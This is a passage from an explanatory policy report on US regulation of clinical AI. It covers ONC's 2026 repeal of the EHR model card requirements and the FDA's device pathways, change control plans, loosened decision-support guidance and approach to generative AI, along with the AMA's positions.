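ONC gave several reasons besides the vendors' complaint about unequal treatment. One was President Trump's instruction to review actions taken under Biden's executive order. ONC acknowledged that its proposal for model cards predated Biden's order, but said the two shared many objectives. It also argued that the requirements burdened vendors and held back innovation.

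ONC's most important argument was that nobody seemed to be using the cards. It said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no evidence that hospitals had dropped a bad algorithm, or tested one on their own patients, because of the rule. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and clinicians choose their tools.

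This was a reversal, because ONC had expected large benefits two years earlier. It had estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. That estimate depended on assumptions about how hospitals would behave, and by late 2025 ONC had found no research to support it.

But the lack of public evidence that anyone used the cards is only weak evidence that nobody did. Vendors had begun to deploy them only at the start of 2025, so ONC was judging them after less than a year. Hospitals had little reason to publish how they chose their software, and a committee that rejected a model after reading its card would rarely announce it. HTI-1 created a separate system for vendors to report how people use certified software, which HHS (2023) said would give more insight into the software's role in care, but the first measures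 covered the exchange of health data, not model cards. The report that clinicians lacked time for the cards came from the vendors who had to produce them.

Supporters of the cards had little data of their own. Their better argument was that ONC had misunderstood who the cards were for. Michael Craige, the head of Precoh, wrote in The Regulatory Review that the main readers were hospital purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees, who needed a standard way to compare products and check them later. He proposed keeping the cards and making them machine-readable so hospitals could monitor them continuously.

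This is a good answer to the complaint that doctors are too busy to read the cards, because a hospital committee could read a card once and protect hundreds of doctors who never saw it. But it doesn't fully answer ONC, which had also found no evidence that administrators used the cards. It also changes the case for the rule somewhat, because Ehrenfeld had presented the information as something physicians themselves wanted. If few of them opened the cards, that argument is weaker than it sounded in 2023.

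### What ONC decided in October 2026

Several groups asked ONC to keep the AI requirements or warned about removing them. The California Attorney General (2026) compared a model card to a nutrition label and said the card could reveal a risk of biased results, for example through its description of the training data. AMIA (2026), the medical informatics association, supported ONC's general aim of reducing burdens but warned that removing the transparency criteria could create unintended risks. Managers of medical practices were also concerned about the effect on transparency, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed their removal.

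ONC did give way on other parts of the proposal. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule eliminates 14 criteria rather than the proposed 34 and keeps the basic privacy and security requirements. ONC also postponed its decisions on information blocking, the practice of obstructing the exchange of health data, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). But it still removed the model card and AI risk management requirements. The repeal extends beyond predictive AI to the requirement to show the source of ordinary guideline-based advice.

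HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lighter certification will bring more companies into the market and give providers more choice. That may well happen, but a hospital with more sepsis models to choose from also has more use for a standard way to compare them. The EHR Association (2026) was still studying the final rule when it responded but was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

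The repeal conflicts with the AMA's call for mandatory disclosure. It also makes it harder for doctors and hospitals to comply with the Section 1557 civil rights rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified the repeal partly by saying that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the Section 1557 rule. But many tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review, and the Section 1557 rule requires providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use traits such as race or age. HTI-1 required vendors to supply that information. After December 28, vendors will no longer have to do so, though the providers' duty will remain.

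Vendors can keep publishing model cards voluntarily, and hospitals can write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system probably has enough bargaining power to insist on this, but a small practice that buys a standard package probably doesn't, and is also less likely to have anyone on staff who could test a sepsis model.

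## The FDA's oversight of AI-enabled devices and the tools outside it

Unlike ONC, the FDA can keep an AI product off the market until the company shows that it is safe and effective. But its authority covers only products that count as medical devices, and even for those it rarely requires a clinical trial. Ehrenfeld and the AMA wanted the FDA to adapt its rules to software and to make developers tell doctors more about their products. The AMA also worried about generative AI, most of which the FDA did not review. The FDA has since made it easier for companies to update AI devices, and in January 2026 it widened the range of software they can sell without its review.

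### What makes software a medical device

Whether software is a device depends mainly on how its developer intends it to be used. AI counts as a device if it is meant, for example, to diagnose or treat disease, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains. Congress narrowed this definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes software for hospital administration, healthy living, patient records, and storing or transferring data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

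The law also excludes some clinical decision support, software that helps a doctor choose a diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions, and a product has to meet all of them:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
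- It supports the decisions of a health professional, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation and not rely mainly on the software.

A program that suggests several antibiotics from a patient's chart and shows the guideline behind them could meet all four conditions, but one that looks for strokes on CT scans could not, even if it showed the basis for its findings. The last condition is close to the AMA's idea of augmented intelligence, because the doctor has to make the decision. It also lets a developer sometimes avoid FDA review by making a program more transparent.

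### How a device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI products are in Class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. The maker of a new program for flagging strokes can therefore compare it with an older one and does not have to prove that patients do better. The shares in the table come from IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by a life sciences consultancy.

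| Route | Which devices it is for | What the company has to show | Share of AI devices through 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device on sale | That the product is substantially equivalent to that device | 96.7% |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | Reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective | 2.9% |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence that supports approval | 0.4% |

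In its November 2024 paper, the AMA put the number of AI devices at 882 as of May 2024. The FDA's list of September 4, 2026 has 1,614, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Some of the increase comes from devices that the FDA added to the list long after authorizing them. The newer list has 947 devices that the FDA had authorized by mid-May 2024, according to IntuitionLabs. But authorizations have also increased. The FDA authorized 335 of the listed devices in 2025, compared with 42 from 1995 through 2015. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by looking for AI terms in public summaries and device classifications.

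The FDA designed this system for products that stay much the same after review. A developer may want to retrain an AI model every few months, and each significant change can require a new submission. To address this, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, in which a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. The FDA finalized its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, according to IntuitionLabs, and the current version dates from August 2025. One industry analysis counted 295 AI devices for 2025, of which 30 had such a plan.

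A plan covers only the changes a company intends to make. A model can become less accurate even if its code stays the same, for example when a hospital starts treating older patients. Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after hospitals install them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In 2017 the FDA announced a more radical change, a program called Pre-Cert that would have assessed software companies as well as their products. Companies that passed would have faced a lighter review, and might have been able to sell low-risk software with no review. Nine manufacturers took part in a pilot, but the FDA shelved the program and returned to its traditional review routes, according to the AMA.

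### Ehrenfeld's case and the FDA's reply

As the AMA's president-elect, Ehrenfeld gave his view of the FDA at a 2023 forum on device regulation hosted by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Lubell reports in *As health care AI advances rapidly, what role for regulators?* that Ehrenfeld argued a framework designed for hardware is a poor fit for AI tools. He wanted only safe, clinically validated, high-quality products to reach the market, but warned against rules that overburden developers. He also said the system should limit physicians' liability.

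He then suggested four questions doctors should ask before they use a tool. Does it work? Will insurance pay for it? Who is accountable if something goes wrong? Will it work in my practice? On the first question, he compared AI to drugs and said "we've got to see the clinical evidence for efficacy." When he repeated the list in 2024, he asked the accountability question more pointedly: "If something goes wrong, will I be liable?"

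FDA clearance partly answers the first question and does little to answer the other three. Medicare and private insurers decide what to pay for. As of mid-2024, the Medicare agency had assigned payment to only about ten AI devices, according to trade reporting cited by IntuitionLabs. Courts mostly decide who is liable. Whether a tool works in a particular practice depends on its patients and staff, so a hospital may have to do its own testing.

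Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device center, spoke at the same forum. He doubted that the agency would ever have enough staff to evaluate every medical algorithm individually. "There's no one entity that can do this," he said, and he suggested involving accredited third parties.

Shuren's answer points to a difficulty in Ehrenfeld's position. If the FDA held AI to the standard for drugs, it would need far more staff, and developers would have to pay for trials that almost none of them now run. Outside reviewers could share the work if they were independent of the developers whose products they assess. The FDA already lets private organizations review some 510(k) submissions, but by late 2023 they had handled only about 3 percent of those for AI devices.

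Private bodies have had more influence through technical standards, which Ehrenfeld helped to write. In a speech reported by Taschetta-Millane (2023), he described his work on applying ISO 14971, the device industry's risk management standard, to machine learning. AAMI and its British counterpart had published joint guidance on the subject, and Ehrenfeld said the FDA had recognized it. Developers can use such guidance to plan for known problems, including systems that change their outputs without a clinician's oversight, but following it does not show that a product helps patients.

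### What companies disclose about cleared devices

The AMA's main complaint about cleared devices was that doctors could not learn enough about them. In November 2024 it wrote that the FDA had proposed guidance for developers but had not dealt with subjects that matter to physicians, such as transparency and labeling. That June the FDA had published transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators, but companies did not have to follow them. The AMA called the lack of mandates "a critical gap."

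The research on cleared devices supports the AMA's position. A review of 691 devices found randomized trial data reported for only 1.6 percent and patient health outcomes for fewer than 1 percent. Companies recalled 5.8 percent, mostly for software defects, according to IntuitionLabs. Craige's article in The Regulatory Review cites a 2025 analysis which found that most of the summaries companies publish after 510(k) clearance lacked details on study design, sample size, and patient demographics.

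These figures don't prove that the devices are bad. The FDA warns that the public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit, so the agency may have seen evidence that doctors can't. Not every product needs a randomized trial. A company can use stored scans to show that a program measures tumor size accurately. A trial matters more when a company suggests that its alerts will save lives, because doctors may ignore the alerts or respond too late. But a hospital that reads a thin summary can't tell whether the company tested its product well and kept the results private, or hardly tested it. Better labeling would help with that even if the FDA asked for no new studies.

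When the FDA first proposed a framework for machine learning in 2019, the AMA replied that a focus on patient outcomes should be a "foundational requirement" of developing the technology, according to Robeznieks in *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*.

In January 2025, two months after the AMA's paper, the FDA issued more detailed draft guidance. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what companies should submit about an AI device and how they should manage it over its lifetime. The osteopathic physicians' association, AOA (2025), wanted the FDA to make several of these recommendations mandatory and to have labels describe the patients in the training data. Two device makers' trade groups, AdvaMed and MDMA, instead asked for a comprehensive revision, and MDMA wanted a second draft and another round of comments, RAPS reported.

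The AMA was less specific in its July 2025 statement on the White House's AI action plan. It described the FDA's approach to AI devices as "still evolving" and asked again for clear and consistent rules. Even if the FDA finalizes the draft, companies will not be legally bound to follow it, because FDA guidance only makes recommendations. A binding rule on labels would come closer to what the AMA wanted.

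### The AMA's objection to FDA control of laboratory tests

While Ehrenfeld was president, the AMA opposed an expansion of the FDA's authority over the diagnostic tests that many laboratories design for their own use. For decades the FDA had chosen not to enforce its device rules for these tests. In 2023 it proposed to end that policy over four years. Most of the tests might then have needed FDA review.

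The American Medical Association submitted its objections on December 4, 2023. It expected laboratories to drop some tests and send samples elsewhere, which would delay care and raise costs. It asked the FDA to pause and work out an approach better suited to laboratories. The FDA went ahead with the rule in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

This position can be reconciled with the AMA's view of AI. In both cases, the association said that ordinary device rules fit the product badly and asked for a tailored approach. Laboratories must also meet separate federal quality standards, while developers of AI tools outside the FDA's authority may face no comparable checks.

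But the AMA considered the lack of FDA oversight a dangerous gap for chatbots and tolerable, at least for the time being, for laboratory tests, even though a wrong result from either can lead to the wrong treatment. Its warnings about cost and access also closely resemble those that software companies make about AI regulation. One difference is that physicians, including some AMA members, run many of the laboratories, while technology companies build most of the AI. As with the Section 1557 rule, the AMA was more skeptical of regulation when its own members would have had to comply.

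### What the FDA stopped policing in 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on clinical decision support, then reissued it later that month. The four conditions in the law stayed the same, but the agency now reads them more generously. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes Commissioner Marty Makary, who said in a video that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." Gonzalez and Newberger found it unusual that the FDA had made such changes without first asking for public comment.

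The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated software that gave a doctor a single answer or a risk score as a device. The FDA still considers software that gives a single, specific answer to be outside the exemption. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. It can change this policy without new legislation.

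One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A company can now sell it without FDA review, but the FDA will still regulate a version that predicts heart problems within the next 24 hours. At the FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* in March 2026, an official explained that people rely too much on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else. A sepsis alert would probably remain a device for the same reason.

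The FDA also seems to expect less explanation from developers who want the exemption. It now recommends a summary of the software's general approach and warns against overloading doctors with information. Gonzalez and Newberger welcomed the change as good for companies that want to protect their technology. Doctors who want to know how a model works have less reason to welcome it, especially since ONC had proposed a week earlier to end its own disclosure rules for health records.

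The new policy is hard to reconcile with Ehrenfeld's demand that only validated tools reach the market. Gonzalez and Newberger, who thought the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, still asked whether it had put innovation ahead of patient safety. They pointed out that risk scores without proper validation can endanger patients.

There is also a good argument for the change. According to an AEI article, many makers of electronic records left out useful analytical features because they could have subjected the whole record system to FDA review. Patients don't benefit from a rule that keeps helpful warnings out of their records. Still, the FDA could have required some evidence of accuracy in exchange for lighter oversight.

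The agency has also considered dropping advance review for some radiology products. According to a notice on GovInfo, it received a petition to exempt several types of software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The software includes programs that detect suspected cancers and others that move urgent scans up the queue. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) has a September 16 entry for another notice on the exemption. Aidoc, where Ehrenfeld now works, sells software of this kind.

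Each of these steps would ease the staff shortage that Shuren described. But he had suggested that accredited outsiders help with reviews, while under these policies some products would get no advance review from anyone.

### Generative AI and the limits of the device definition

The AMA also complained that tools such as ChatGPT escape the device definition. It was right about the gap, but the cause is the law's focus on intended use, not an exemption for generative AI. A chatbot sold to diagnose pneumonia would be a medical device, while a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims usually isn't, even if thousands of doctors ask it for diagnoses. The focus on intended use also affects older kinds of software.

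Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also does not intend to regulate software that turns a radiologist's own written findings into a draft report with a recommended diagnosis, if the radiologist reviews the result and the other conditions hold. Carey writes in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that this could lead to wider use of large language models in radiology. Software that reads the image itself, as Aidoc's planned chest X-ray product does, is still a device.

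The Congressional Research Service found that the FDA had apparently not authorized any generative AI device by June 2026, and MedTech Dive reported in September that none was on the market. In March the agency gave Breakthrough status to RecovryAI's generative tool for patients, but that status does not allow the company to sell it. The FDA also plans to mark devices that contain large language models on its public list, which would give doctors a little of the transparency the AMA has asked for.

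In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate generative AI devices. The approach is loosely based on how doctors are trained and examined. A developer would first test the model on benchmarks, then confirm in a clinical setting that it performs as intended. The FDA would also expect closer monitoring of riskier products after release. Monitoring matters because a single update can change how a model behaves.

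The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. Comments were due by October 19, 2026. Even if the FDA adopts the whole approach, it would apply only to products that meet the device definition, which leaves out most general chatbots.
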